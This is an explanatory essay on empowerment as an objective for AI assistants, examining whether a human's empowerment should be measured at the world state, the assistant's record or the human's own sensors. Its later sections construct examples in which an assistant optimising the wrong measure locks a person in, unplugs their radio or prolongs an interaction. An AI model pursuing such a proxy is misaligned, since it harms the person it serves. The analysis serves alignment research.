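# Whose Sensors? Measuring a Human's Empowerment Through an Assistant's Observations

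## What empowerment measures and why the outcome variable matters

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much an agent's possible actions can change what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in their 2005 paper *Empowerment* because they wanted a utility function that would suit any organism or robot, whatever its body or task. They argued that goods as different as the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account all widen the range of things an agent can do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, give the example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open.

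An AI assistant can pursue the same quantity on behalf of the human it helps. This is attractive because the assistant does not need to know what the human wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, but it would have to know where the person is going, and the person would become a passenger. If the robot moved the objects aside instead, that would help with any destination, and the person would still do the walking.

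To train a robot to do this, its designers need a number that goes up when the hallway clears. Empowerment is one such number, but its value depends on the outcome variable, the variable the designers treat as "what happens next".

### From information to empowerment

Suppose a person in a corridor chooses one of four doors, each leading to a different room. A friend who later learns only which room the person ended up in can work out which door they chose.

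Information theory answers with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a variable X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the values X can take. Four equally likely rooms have an entropy of 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the right one. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For an action A and an outcome S′,

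I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. If each door always leads to its own room, this uncertainty is zero, and the mutual information is the full 2 bits.

This figure depends on the person's habits. Someone who always takes the first door produces no uncertainty about the room and so no information, however many doors stand open. Channel capacity removes the dependence on habit. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can produce, and engineers use it to state how much a noisy telephone line could carry if the sender used it as well as possible. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to a later outcome:

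E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the starting situation, A is the action or sequence of actions, S′ is the outcome variable, and p(a) is the set of probabilities with which the agent might choose each action.

In a world without noise, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes, as Salge and colleagues show in their survey. Each action has exactly one outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero and only H(S′) is left to maximise. H(S′) is highest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely. Four doors to four different rooms give 2 bits, but if they lead to only two rooms they give 1 bit, because two of the doors add no new outcome.

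The maximisation handles cases where some outcomes can be reached by more options than others. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) gives an example with three options, where the first leads to one state and the other two both lead to another. Choosing evenly among the three yields about 0.92 bits. Choosing the first option half the time yields exactly 1 bit, so the three options count as two.

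Du and colleagues describe a corridor with four doors that a robot can open for a person. Door A is too small for the person, door B leads to one place, and doors C and D both lead to another. With every door shut, the person can only stay put, so empowerment is zero. If the robot opens B, the person can go through it or stay in the corridor, and empowerment rises to 1 bit. Opening C as well gives three possible outcomes and raises empowerment to about 1.58 bits. Opening A and D after that adds nothing to the person's empowerment.

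Noise lowers channel capacity even when every outcome remains reachable. If two doors lead to different rooms but a faulty mechanism sends the person to the wrong room one time in ten, capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. If the mechanism errs half the time, capacity is zero, because the person can still end up in either room but their choice of door doesn't affect which one.

The maximising probabilities are used only to score a situation and don't describe what the agent will do. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives the example of an agent at the top of a cliff. The agent may prefer a spot from which it could jump, because jumping adds one more distinguishable outcome, but never jump, because it would have few options at the bottom.

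### How far ahead, and with how much feedback

Computing empowerment requires fixing two settings. One is the horizon, the number of steps between the start of the action sequence and the moment when the outcome is measured. A short horizon misses most of what matters to a person. Over one second, for example, it makes little difference whether the front door is locked. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, point out that an object the agent could manipulate has no effect on empowerment until the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach it, at which point empowerment jumps.

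As the horizon gets longer, the number of action sequences grows much faster than the number of outcomes. On an open grid where an agent can step in four directions or stand still, five steps allow 3,125 sequences, but they end in only 61 different squares, so the agent's empowerment is about 5.9 bits. The designer chooses the horizon. *AvE* uses a fixed number of steps. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), a later method for training assistants, draws the number of steps at random, with smaller numbers more likely.

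The other setting is whether the agent can react along the way. In the open-loop version, the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance. In the closed-loop version, each action can depend on what has happened so far. The 2005 definition and the one in *AvE* are both open-loop, mostly because that version is far easier to compute. In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues expected the difference between the two versions to be small in most scenarios.

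Gregor and colleagues found that in noisy worlds, an agent that fixes its actions in advance (open-loop) can reliably reach fewer states than one that reacts to what it observes (closed-loop). They note that people cross cities safely all the time, but a person who planned every step in advance would almost certainly be hit by a car. They trained both kinds of agent in grid worlds where random pushes knocked the agent off course. In the largest, a four-room grid 25 squares wide with 25 steps to act, the open-loop agent could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 different states and the closed-loop agent 45.9, a gap of more than 3 bits. An open-loop score can also steer an agent the wrong way. In another of their worlds, a wrong move in an open area leaves the agent stuck for a long time. The open-loop calculation ranked a cramped corridor above the open area, though an agent that watches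 where it is going can cross that area safely.

Closed-loop empowerment needs directed information instead of ordinary mutual information. When actions respond to observations, each affects the other, and ordinary mutual information would count it as influence when an agent merely copies what it sees. Directed information counts only the direction from actions to outcomes. At each step, it adds the information that the actions so far provide about the newest outcome, beyond what earlier outcomes already provided. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) adopts this as the more general definition of empowerment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) do the same in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, and apply it to the whole path of states, not just the last one.

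Feedback also makes perception matter at a second point. A person who can see an obstacle can steer round it, but a robot's camera pointed at the same obstacle doesn't help the person unless the robot passes the warning on. Perception matters at the outset too. In the 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues use the word "context" for what the agent knows about its situation when it chooses. Suppose one switch controls a lamp and another controls a fan, and someone rewires them at random every night. A person who knows today's wiring has 1 bit of control over which of the two comes on, while a person who doesn't know it has none, even though the house and the switches are identical.

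### Possible influence and influence in use

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* drops the maximisation. Its objective, which it calls effective empowerment, is the mutual information between the human's actions and later states under the behaviour that the human and the assistant actually follow. The practical reason is that an assistant learning from a real person has samples of what that person does, but none of what they would do if they were trying to transmit as many bits as possible.

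Maximised and effective empowerment can differ a great deal. If a person has two open doors and always takes the one to the kitchen, their maximised empowerment is 1 bit and their effective empowerment is zero. Effective empowerment would also be zero if the other door were locked, so on this measure a settled preference looks the same as a lack of choice.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, in the closed-loop case, the information generated by actual behaviour never exceeds the capacity. Someone who pursues one known goal by a fixed plan generates none, because information appears only when behaviour varies. It can vary because the person's goal changes between occasions or because the person acts partly at random. If our person wants the kitchen on half the days and the garden on the other half, effective empowerment returns to 1 bit.

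### Four things that could count as the outcome

The examples so far took the outcome to be the room or the square on the grid, but Klyubin and colleagues recognized in 2005 that the outcome is itself a choice. Suppose a reader can turn a page with either hand. If the outcome is which page lies open at the end, the choice of hand is worth zero bits. If the outcome is what the reader sees and feels on the way, the choice is worth 1 bit. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but a patient who never perceives any result will never know of this power. Klyubin and colleagues therefore defined what an agent does "solely in terms of what it perceives", and set aside how much influence it might seem to have from a "god's eye view". Their S stands for the state of a sensor, whereas in *AvE* and most later work on assistants S stands for the state of the environment.

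The empowerment formula works with either the world's state or an observation of it as the outcome variable. Klyubin and colleagues note that any function of the variables downstream of the actions can replace the sensor. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, states that in noiseless worlds, empowerment over any chosen variable is the logarithm of the number of values of that variable the actions can reach. He also shows that capacity measured at the world's state can exceed capacity measured at an observation of it by at most the uncertainty about the state that can remain once the observation is known. If a display shows a valve's four positions as two readings, each covering two positions, the gap is at most 1 bit. If a person perceives a small fraction of what a simulator tracks, the bound is loose and the gap can be very large.

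Choosing the outcome variable is not much of a problem when a single agent calculates its own empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) requires that the agent be able to calculate the measure from its own sensor values and world model, so the same agent acts, perceives and calculates. With an assistant, the human acts and perceives, but the assistant calculates the human's empowerment from whatever data it has. At least four different things could then serve as the outcome variable, and the example of a robot that cleans a living room shows how they differ.

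The world state is everything true of the room, down to the position of each grain of dust, and nobody has access to all of it.

The recorded state consists of the variables that the robot, or the simulator it trained in, has data on. For a cleaning robot, these might be a map of the furniture, a dirt reading for each patch of floor and its battery charge.

The human's sensors are the variables through which the person perceives the room. The person sees the carpet and hears the motor, and can smell a spill that the robot may be unable to detect. But the person cannot see under the sofa, where the robot's dirt readings are good.

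What the human cares about differs from both the state of the world and what the human perceives. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle lies, so a vast number of world states reduce to a few that matter. People can also care about things they can't currently perceive, such as whether the back door is locked when it is out of sight, so what they care about isn't simply a coarser version of what they perceive.

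Published definitions often merge some of these. Both *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that everyone perceives the complete state, which makes the first three coincide. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses the word "sensor" for a matrix that picks out the parts of the future state an agent seeks to control, which combines what the agent perceives with what it cares about. Salge and Polani, by contrast, gave the human and the robot separate sensors within one model.

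An assistant that maximises empowerment will increase the person's control over whatever its outcome variable records. If the outcome is the recorded state, a robot could raise its score by giving the person fine control over the dirt readings under the sofa. If the outcome is what the human senses, the robot would gain nothing from that, but it would also gain nothing from letting the person lock the back door from an armchair where they can't see it. When a human acts and an assistant calculates the empowerment, which of the four variables should be the outcome?

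## 2005 to 2017: from an agent's own sensors to the human's

For the first decade of research on empowerment, this choice rarely came up, because researchers measured agents that did their own perceiving.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv took the idea from the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that animals and people normally view a place in terms of what they can perceive and do there. They therefore built their 2005 definition from the agent's sensors and its actuators, the parts it acts with. Everything in between, including the agent's own limbs, became part of the channel. Nobody needs to tell such an agent what its sensor readings mean. Klyubin and colleagues also suggested that a researcher could use empowerment to score creatures in a simulated evolution without the creatures knowing about it, though the researcher would still measure it at the creatures' own sensors.

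A physical robot's body determines which sensors those are. *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of swapping a robot's greyscale camera for a colour one, which might let it distinguish more of the consequences of its actions. The robot's builder chooses the camera, and that choice determines the outcome variable.

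In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues tested how much a Sony AIBO robot dog could raise its empowerment using only its own data. The dog lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds, while an infrared sensor in its head measured the distance to whatever was in front. The researchers sometimes placed a book in front of the sensor, which changed how a tilt affected the reading. They then searched for the two-state memory, updated only from the dog's actions and readings, that would raise its empowerment the most. Although nobody had specified the book as a variable, the best memories did almost as well as a direct signal of its presence whenever knowing about the book made a sizeable difference to empowerment.

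A simulated agent has no body to determine its sensors, so its designers choose them. The same 2008 paper includes a simulated cart with a pole hinged to its top. The agent can push the cart left or right, and its empowerment is the capacity from ten pushes to the angle of the pole. A controller that always chose the push leading to the highest empowerment kept the pole upright, although nobody set that as a goal. But the researchers left the cart's position and speed out of the outcome variable, so control over where the cart ended up did not add to the agent's empowerment.

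### A box that the agent cannot see

The clearest demonstration of how a sensor affects empowerment also dates from 2005. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put an agent on the open grid from the horizon example, where five steps can end on any of 61 squares (5.93 bits), and gave it a sensor for its own position.

They then placed a box on one square and varied whether the agent could push the box and whether the agent's sensor also reported where the box was. The five-step empowerment of the squares around the box was as follows.

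| | Box that stays put | Box that the agent can push |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reports the agent's position only | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Sensor reports the agent's and the box's positions | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

A fixed box blocks some of the agent's movements, so empowerment drops slightly near it. Sensing the box makes no difference, because the agent cannot change the box in any way a sensor would detect.

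With the pushable box, however, empowerment depends on what the agent senses. Suppose the agent stands right beside the box and has two steps. It can end on 13 squares, three of which it can reach with or without moving the box. For example, it ends where it started if it stands still twice, or if it steps forward, pushing the box, and then steps back. An agent that senses the box can tell these cases apart, so it has 16 outcomes, or 4 bits, compared with 13 outcomes, or 3.7 bits, for an agent that senses only its own position. Over five steps the gap grows to almost 2 bits.

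In their later survey, Salge and colleagues stress that the sensor doesn't let the agent do anything more to the world. An agent that doesn't sense the box still moves it, but its empowerment map is flat, as if the box weren't there. Following that map would give the agent no reason to go near the box. For the best squares, an observer who can see the box would calculate 7.79 bits, and the agent would calculate 5.93. Since the agent was calculating for its own benefit, Klyubin and colleagues could treat the lower figure as correct.

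### Letting empowerment choose the sensor

If the score depends on the sensor, it can also be used to rank sensors. Klyubin and colleagues tried this in 2005 and extended the experiment in 2008. A source at the centre of their grid gave off a signal that weakened with the square of the distance. Each sensor had up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around the agent and reported which one picked up the strongest signal. The researchers evolved the sensors over 1,000 generations, scoring each by the agent's four-step empowerment minus a very small penalty for every detector.

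For an agent starting at the source, the best sensor reached 4.32 bits, the maximum for 20 different readings. For an agent 20 squares east of the source, it reached only 3.25 bits. The evolved sensors also changed shape with distance, although nobody had programmed them to. Up to 11 squares from the source, evolution produced a compact blob of detectors, which indicated roughly where the agent was relative to the source. From 12 squares outwards, it produced a thin arc, which indicated only the direction of the source.

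When the reverse experiment fixed the sensor and let the agent's set of possible moves evolve, many different sets scored equally well. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that a sensor has to fit its surroundings much more closely than a set of actions does, because an agent can choose its actions freely but has to take information from the world in whatever form it comes.

These experiments gave sensible answers because they limited the number of detectors and penalised each one. Choosing the outcome variable for a human by favouring the sensors with the highest empowerment would probably need similar limits. Salge and colleagues describe what happens without any limit. If a sensor also recorded every action the agent had ever taken, each sequence of actions would produce a different reading. On the grid with five steps, all 3,125 sequences would count as separate outcomes and every square would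 score 11.6 bits, so the measure could not help the agent choose where to go. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the gods who had to act through limited human fighters in the Trojan War.

### A robot that calculates for a human

The question of whose sensors to use became pressing when researchers had one agent raise the empowerment of another. In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed that a robot do this for a human, as a substitute for the Three Laws of Robotics that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out in 1942. Those laws required a robot not to harm people or let them come to harm, to obey them, and to protect itself. Salge and Polani objected that robots can't apply a word like "harm", partly because robots perceive the world so differently from people, and partly because people themselves argue in court about what it means. They wanted quantities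 that a robot could calculate and use as a secondary guide to behaviour while doing its main job, not a complete ethics.

Their model has five variables that repeat at every time step: the human's actions, the human's sensors, the robot's actions, the robot's sensors, and the rest of the world. Human and robot both act on the same world, but each perceives it through its own sensors. Three channels through this network give three quantities:

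- Robot empowerment is the capacity from the robot's actions to the robot's sensors. It stands in for the law of self-protection.
- Human empowerment is the capacity from the human's actions to the human's sensors, and the robot chooses its own actions to keep it high. It stands in for the law against harm.
- Human-to-robot transfer empowerment is the capacity from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. It stands in for the law of obedience.

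Salge and Polani illustrated each quantity in a simulated room where a human and a robot could move freely. Each could sense only its own position.

In the simulation of robot empowerment, a safety mechanism switched the robot off whenever it came within a set distance of the human, so its empowerment there was zero. Its empowerment also depended on how well it could predict where the human would go. When the model had the human heading for the upper left instead of moving at random, the zone of low empowerment shifted that way and its edge became sharper. Robot empowerment alone gives a robot no reason to stay near people, and some reason to avoid unpredictable ones. An earlier physical robot that Salge and Polani describe steered by a map of its own empowerment while it followed a person, and it stayed out of narrow passages, but its designers had programmed it separately to follow the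 person.

Human empowerment did better in a room where a laser beam barred the human's way. The robot could block the beam with its body without being harmed. Human empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, because the human could then walk past. This result didn't require telling the robot that lasers were bad or that people wanted to cross the room. Human empowerment was low when the robot stood beside the human and obstructed movement, and it didn't vary when the robot was far away. The benefit of blocking the beam appeared only when the human was close enough to get past it within the horizon.

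But in the simulation, the robot protects only the human's ability to move, because the human's sensor registers only position. A robot that darkened the room would score just as well, as long as the human could still walk to the same places.

To study transfer empowerment, Salge and Polani reused the room with the safety mechanism. By stepping towards the robot or away from it, the human could decide whether it stopped, and the robot's position reflected that choice. Transfer empowerment was therefore higher in a ring around the human, at the distance where the robot switches off. The robot's own empowerment began to fall in the same ring. They point out that control over a shared variable is a limited resource, so if the human has full control of the robot's position, the robot has none.

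In another version, the robot copied the human's movements whenever it had a clear line of sight. Transfer empowerment was then highest where the robot could see the human but wasn't close enough to be shut down. The human's influence in this version depends on the robot's own perception and response, which its designers can improve, whereas in the shutdown simulation the human affects the robot directly. Salge and Polani prefer the human-to-robot direction to its opposite for two reasons. A robot can learn to respond more reliably, but people shouldn't have to adjust their own responses to raise a robot's score. A robot trying to raise its influence on the human's sensors would also have an incentive to take control away from the human.

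The measure scores a robot highly for responding consistently to the human's actions, regardless of which response goes with which action. A robot that always walked in the opposite direction to the human would score as well as one that followed. Salge and Polani expect that people could learn a consistent mapping and use their movements as simple commands.

Transfer empowerment also departs from the 2005 definition. Klyubin and colleagues had set aside influence that only the neurosurgeon can see, whereas transfer empowerment measures that kind of influence, with the robot in the neurosurgeon's place. If a person wandering about shuts down a robot behind them and never finds out, the robot's sensors register the effect and it counts in full.

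Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment alone might be enough if the horizon were long enough, because a robot planning far ahead would take into account that it must stay working and responsive to help the human later. Their simulations use only short horizons, so they don't test this.

### A companion in a dungeon game

A year earlier, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton had used similar quantities in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*. NPCs, or non-player characters, are game characters controlled by the computer. The paper used a simple dungeon crawler, a computer game in which a player and a companion move through rooms and corridors and fight enemies. On each turn, a character can step, shoot or do nothing.

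The companion looks ahead and picks the action with the highest expected value of 0.5 times the player's empowerment plus 0.3 times transfer empowerment plus 0.2 times its own empowerment. Transfer empowerment here runs from the companion's actions to the player's sensors, the opposite of the direction Salge and Polani later recommended.

The researchers specified what the player and the companion could sense. Both sensed other characters up to two squares away and their own position, direction and health, but not each other's health. Only the player's sensors also reported whether the game was still running, won or lost.

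This division affected the companion's behaviour. In one scenario, an enemy was about to shoot the player. The companion killed the enemy whenever the player's empowerment had a nonzero weight, whatever the other two weights were. When that weight was zero, the companion had no reason to step in, because its own sensors did not detect what happened to the player.

In another scenario the player walked down a narrow corridor. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would have stayed in the middle of the room, where it had the most space to move. It followed the player when transfer empowerment had a weight of at least 0.3. When enemies threatened both characters at once, the companion first saved itself and let the player take a minor injury, then killed the player's attacker, and then dealt with its own attacker. If the injury would have killed the player, the companion sacrificed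 itself instead.

Guckelsberger and colleagues had to make two changes to the companion's model of the game to get this behaviour. At first, the companion protected the player only when it looked more steps ahead than the player had health points left, because a wounded character in the game can do everything a healthy one can until it dies. They changed the model so that wounded characters' actions sometimes fail, which means an injury immediately reduces their empowerment. The companion also avoided the player's line of fire, because its model treated every player action as equally likely, including shooting the companion. They therefore removed from the model the player actions that would probably eliminate the companion's empowerment.

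The study shows that a helper can calculate another character's empowerment at that character's own sensors, and that doing so can produce sensible help. It is thin evidence for anything more, because the researchers tuned the weights by trial on a handful of scenarios they had designed themselves, judged the behaviour by watching it, and didn't test the companion with human players. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) used the same method in reverse to build adversaries that minimise the player's empowerment.

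### Why control that a person can perceive

Salge and Polani draw on psychology to support the idea that control matters when the person can perceive it. They cite Oesterreich's 1979 dissertation, which argued that people should act so that their actions lead to perceivably different outcomes, an idea he called "efficiency divergence". They also cite Seligman's 1975 book *Helplessness* for the claim that people suffer mental health problems when their actions appear to have random outcomes, or always the same one. In experiments they cite by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013), people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

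Only the last of these involves measuring empowerment. Oesterreich gives advice about how to act, and Seligman's work concerns how outcomes appear to people. As Salge and Polani describe them, none of the three compares control that a person can perceive with an equal amount that they can't. That comparison would show whether the human's sensors are the right place to measure empowerment.

People can also have control at their sensors without realizing it. Suppose a thermostat works but takes an hour to warm the room. Someone who turns it up, waits ten minutes and gives up may conclude that the dial does nothing. Over a one-hour horizon their empowerment is still positive, because their skin will register the warmth. Human empowerment requires an action's effect to reach the person's sensors, but the person doesn't have to notice the connection or believe in it. A robot could therefore raise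 someone's empowerment without relieving the kind of helplessness that Seligman described.

### The hidden setting

Salge and Polani point out that discrete empowerment depends on the choice of sensors and actuators in the model. This setting is less obvious than the horizon, which researchers usually describe as the only one needed. Salge and Polani discuss it under the name "partial sensor empowerment", meaning empowerment calculated for only some of the available sensors.

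Leaving sensors out makes the calculation much faster, but it also changes which differences in the world affect the result. They note that an agent that senses only its position will value mobility, while an agent that can see might also value places that offer a variety of views. They suggest that evolution may have discarded animals' sensors that register nothing relevant. A robot usually has more sensors than it needs, so its designers have to choose which ones to include. When the robot is helping a human, the designers' model of the human's sensors determines which of the human's abilities the robot will protect. If Salge and Polani had given their simulated human eyesight as well as a position, a robot could have lowered the human's empowerment by standing between the human and a window.

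The choice of sensors also determines whether human empowerment and transfer empowerment are different quantities. If the human and the robot both sense everything, the two quantities are identical, because both measure the capacity from the same actions to the same outcome variable. If the human senses at least everything the robot does, human empowerment already includes the effects that transfer empowerment measures. In a simulation it is easy to let every agent read the complete state of the world, and Salge and Polani warn that designers must then restrict the sensors to keep the quantities distinct. They want this distinction because they expect a bit of human empowerment to be worth more than a bit of transfer empowerment, and a designer can weight the two differently only if they differ.

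Their restriction, to the human's position on one side and the robot's position on the other, does this neatly, but it doesn't describe what people perceive. Someone sharing a room with a robot can usually see where it is, so a realistic model of the human's sensors would include the robot's position, and the human's power to stop the robot would then count directly towards human empowerment. In these simulations, choosing the human's sensors means deciding which of the human's abilities should count most.

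A robot outside a simulation would need more than such a decision. Salge and Polani acknowledge that it would have to identify the human, know what the human can do, and know how the human perceives the world. They call this "not a trivial problem", though they think a heavily simplified model of human perception could serve across many situations. This departs from Klyubin and colleagues' original idea that an agent needs only its own data to calculate its empowerment. A robot has no access to the human's sensor readings, so it has to calculate the human's empowerment from a model of them.

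In the room with the laser and in the dungeon game, the researchers specified the human's or player's sensors and gave the helper the same specification. The helper's model of those sensors was therefore always correct, and neither study tested a helper that was wrong about what the human or player could perceive.

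## How the measures come apart when human and assistant perceive different things

An assistant with no model of the human's senses can calculate the channel capacity from the human's actions to the state it records and treat the result as human empowerment. In Salge and Polani's terms, this is transfer empowerment, because the channel ends in the assistant's data. Their 2017 definitions are enough to work out how far transfer empowerment can differ from human empowerment, and when the difference leads to worse help. The derivations and examples below are original, except where a source is named.

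### A record that covers everything the person perceives

A denotes the human's actions, R the recorded state at the end of the horizon, and S what the human's sensors register at that moment. The capacity from A to R is the recorded capacity, and the capacity from A to S is human empowerment.

Suppose the record is so complete that the person's actions affect their perception only by way of something in it. Perception can still be blurred or noisy, as long as the noise doesn't depend on the action. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then applies: nobody can get more information about a source out of a processed signal than the signal contained. To see why, expand the information that A shares with R and S together in two ways:

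I(A; R, S) = I(A; R) + I(A; S | R)

I(A; R, S) = I(A; S) + I(A; R | S)

The term I(A; S | R) is zero, because someone who has the record learns nothing more about the action from the person's perception. Therefore I(A; R) = I(A; S) + I(A; R | S). Since I(A; R | S) is never negative, I(A; R) is at least I(A; S). This holds for every way of choosing actions, including the one that maximises I(A; S), so the recorded capacity is at least as large as human empowerment.

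Suppose a thermostat has four settings, from 18 to 21 degrees, and the assistant logs the setting, so the recorded capacity is 2 bits. The person always finds 18 degrees cool and 21 degrees warm, but at 19 or 20 they are as likely to feel cool as warm. Their human empowerment is 1 bit, which they reach by using only the two extreme settings. If they chose evenly among all four, which maximises the recorded capacity, their sensation would carry only half a bit of information about the setting.

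Csaky proves the noiseless version of this inequality. He adds that the two capacities are equal only if the person can tell apart all the states they can bring about.

The inequality fails if an action can affect what the human perceives without affecting the record. Suppose a headset shows its wearer any of 1,024 pictures on request, and the record covers only the room. The wearer then has 10 bits of human empowerment, none of which appears in the record. Csaky considers direct control over a sensor's reading poor evidence of control over the world, and he defines a narrower quantity that counts perceptible influence only where it passes through the world's state.

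In the examples below, S leaves out the person's sensations of their own movements. If S included them, almost every choice of action would count as a perceptible outcome, and the score would be nearly as uninformative as the one Salge and colleagues describe for a sensor that records every past action.

### A record that lacks something the person perceives

Suppose the assistant's only data comes from a camera in the person's glasses, with no microphone. The person sees everything the camera picks up and can also hear. R is now a function of S, so the inequality reverses, and human empowerment is at least as large as the recorded capacity.

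Suppose the person can tune a radio by voice to any of eight stations. The radio gives them 3 bits of human empowerment but adds nothing to the recorded capacity. If the room has only one socket available, the assistant can raise the recorded capacity from 0 bits to 1 by unplugging the radio and plugging in a lamp that the person can switch on and off. This lowers the person's empowerment from 3 bits to 1.

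In most homes, neither the assistant's record nor the person's perception would contain all the information in the other. A cleaning robot has dirt readings from under the sofa, where the person can't see, and the person can smell things that the robot can't detect. In such cases, no inequality establishes which capacity is larger. Csaky's limit on how far capacity at the state can exceed capacity at an observation also holds for this pair, and he proves a counterpart in the other direction. The recorded capacity can fall short of human empowerment by at most the maximum uncertainty about the person's perception that can remain given the record. When the record and the person's perception each contain much that the other lacks, both limits are large and rule out very little.

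The two measures can be equal even when they count different abilities. Suppose the person can send the robot to any of four patches under the sofa and choose any of four scented cleaning fluids. The robot's data shows only the patch, and the person perceives only the scent, so both measures come to 2 bits. If the assistant threw away three of the four fluids, the measure based on the robot's data would stay at 2 bits, while the one based on the person's perception would fall to zero.

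### When a gap changes the assistant's choice

An assistant uses its score to choose among policies, meaning its possible ways of behaving. An error in the score matters only if it changes that choice. For a policy π, define the gap as

G(π) = recorded capacity under π − human empowerment under π

If the gap is the same for every policy, the recorded capacity is human empowerment plus a constant, so both measures rank the policies the same way. The assistant can then overstate the person's empowerment by any amount and still choose the policy that gives them the most.

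For example, a flat might have two doors that both the person and the assistant can see. When the doors are unlocked, the person can leave each one open or shut, which gives four arrangements, or 2 bits on either measure. The flat also has a control with 16 internal settings. The assistant logs these settings, but they change nothing the person can perceive. Connecting the control therefore adds 4 bits to the recorded capacity and none to human empowerment.

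| Assistant's policy | Recorded capacity | Human empowerment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors unlocked, control disconnected | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Doors locked, control connected | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| Doors unlocked, control connected | 6 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |

If the control is always connected, the assistant compares the last two rows. The gap is 4 bits in both, and the assistant unlocks the doors, as the person would want. But if the flat's wiring can power either the door locks or the control, but not both, the assistant must choose between the first two rows. It connects the control and leaves the person locked in.

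The general condition for such a reversal takes one line of algebra. Let a be the policy that is better for the person and b a rival. The assistant ranks b above a exactly when

G(b) − G(a) > human empowerment under a − human empowerment under b

The assistant chooses the control over the doors only if the gap between the two measures grows by more than the empowerment the person loses. In the flat, the gap grows by 4 bits and the person loses 2. If the control had only three settings, worth about 1.58 bits, the gaps would still be unequal, but the assistant would choose the doors. With four settings the two policies would tie, and with five or more the assistant would choose the control.

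When an assistant maximises one measure in place of another, the gap between the two measures can vary across the available policies. Csaky proves that the loss on the measure that matters is at most the largest gap minus the smallest, plus whatever the assistant fell short of the maximum on the measure it pursued. Csaky also shows that the loss can reach this limit. For the choice between the doors and the control, the limit is 4 bits and the loss is 2 bits.

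He warns against checking the gap only at the policy that the assistant chose. In the example of the radio and the lamp, both measures give 1 bit once the assistant has plugged in the lamp, so a designer who compared them only at that point would find that they agree. The measures disagree under the policy the assistant rejected, where the person had 3 bits and the record had none.

If the person's empowerment and the value measured from the assistant's record differ by the same amount in every situation, the assistant still makes the right choice when it has to average over uncertain futures. If the gap varies, it can choose wrongly even when both measures rank the situations in the same order. Suppose three situations give the person 0, 2 and 3 bits of empowerment, but the record gives 0, 2 and 8. The assistant must choose between the second situation for certain and an even chance of the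 first or third. For the person, the certain option is worth 2 bits and the gamble averages 1.5. Measured from the record, the gamble averages 4 bits, so the assistant takes it.

Even a constant gap between the measures can do harm if the assistant adds up its score over time and can influence how long the interaction lasts. Suppose a designer deducts 3 bits for every minute of the person's time, and the person has 2 bits of empowerment throughout. Each minute then scores −1, and the assistant should finish quickly. If the record overstates the person's empowerment by a constant 4 bits, each minute scores +3, and the assistant has a reason to prolong the interaction.

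A simulation in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* suggests how the choice of outcome variable could affect the help an agent gives. In a flock of 100 agents, 99 steered to raise the empowerment of one leader, whose sensor registered only its heading. The 99 lined up with one another, and the leader travelled in the opposite direction. The leader gained control over its heading, while the others gave up their own freedom of direction. The researchers expect different sensors to produce different group behaviour, but they didn't repeat this simulation with another sensor, so it doesn't show how much of the result is due to using heading as the sensor reading.

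### What the person knows before acting

The mismatches so far concern the outcome side of the channel, meaning which effects of an action reach the person's senses. Perception also matters on the context side. In the lamp and fan example, control depended on knowing that day's wiring.

Suppose four identical buttons open four doors, one each, in a random layout that the person cannot see. The person can see all the doors, so the record and the person's senses register the same outcome. Given the layout, each button opens a different door, so the capacity is 2 bits. Averaged over the 24 possible layouts, every button is equally likely to open every door, so the capacity is zero. Someone who sees a door open can tell which button the person pressed only if they know the layout.

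In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues distinguish an "objective" context, the true state of the world, from a "subjective" one, which is limited to what the agent has learned through its own sensors. They define empowerment given a context as the capacity of a channel when both the sender and the receiver know that context. Salge and colleagues report a proof that empowerment with no context is never greater than empowerment with partial context, which is never greater than empowerment given the full state.

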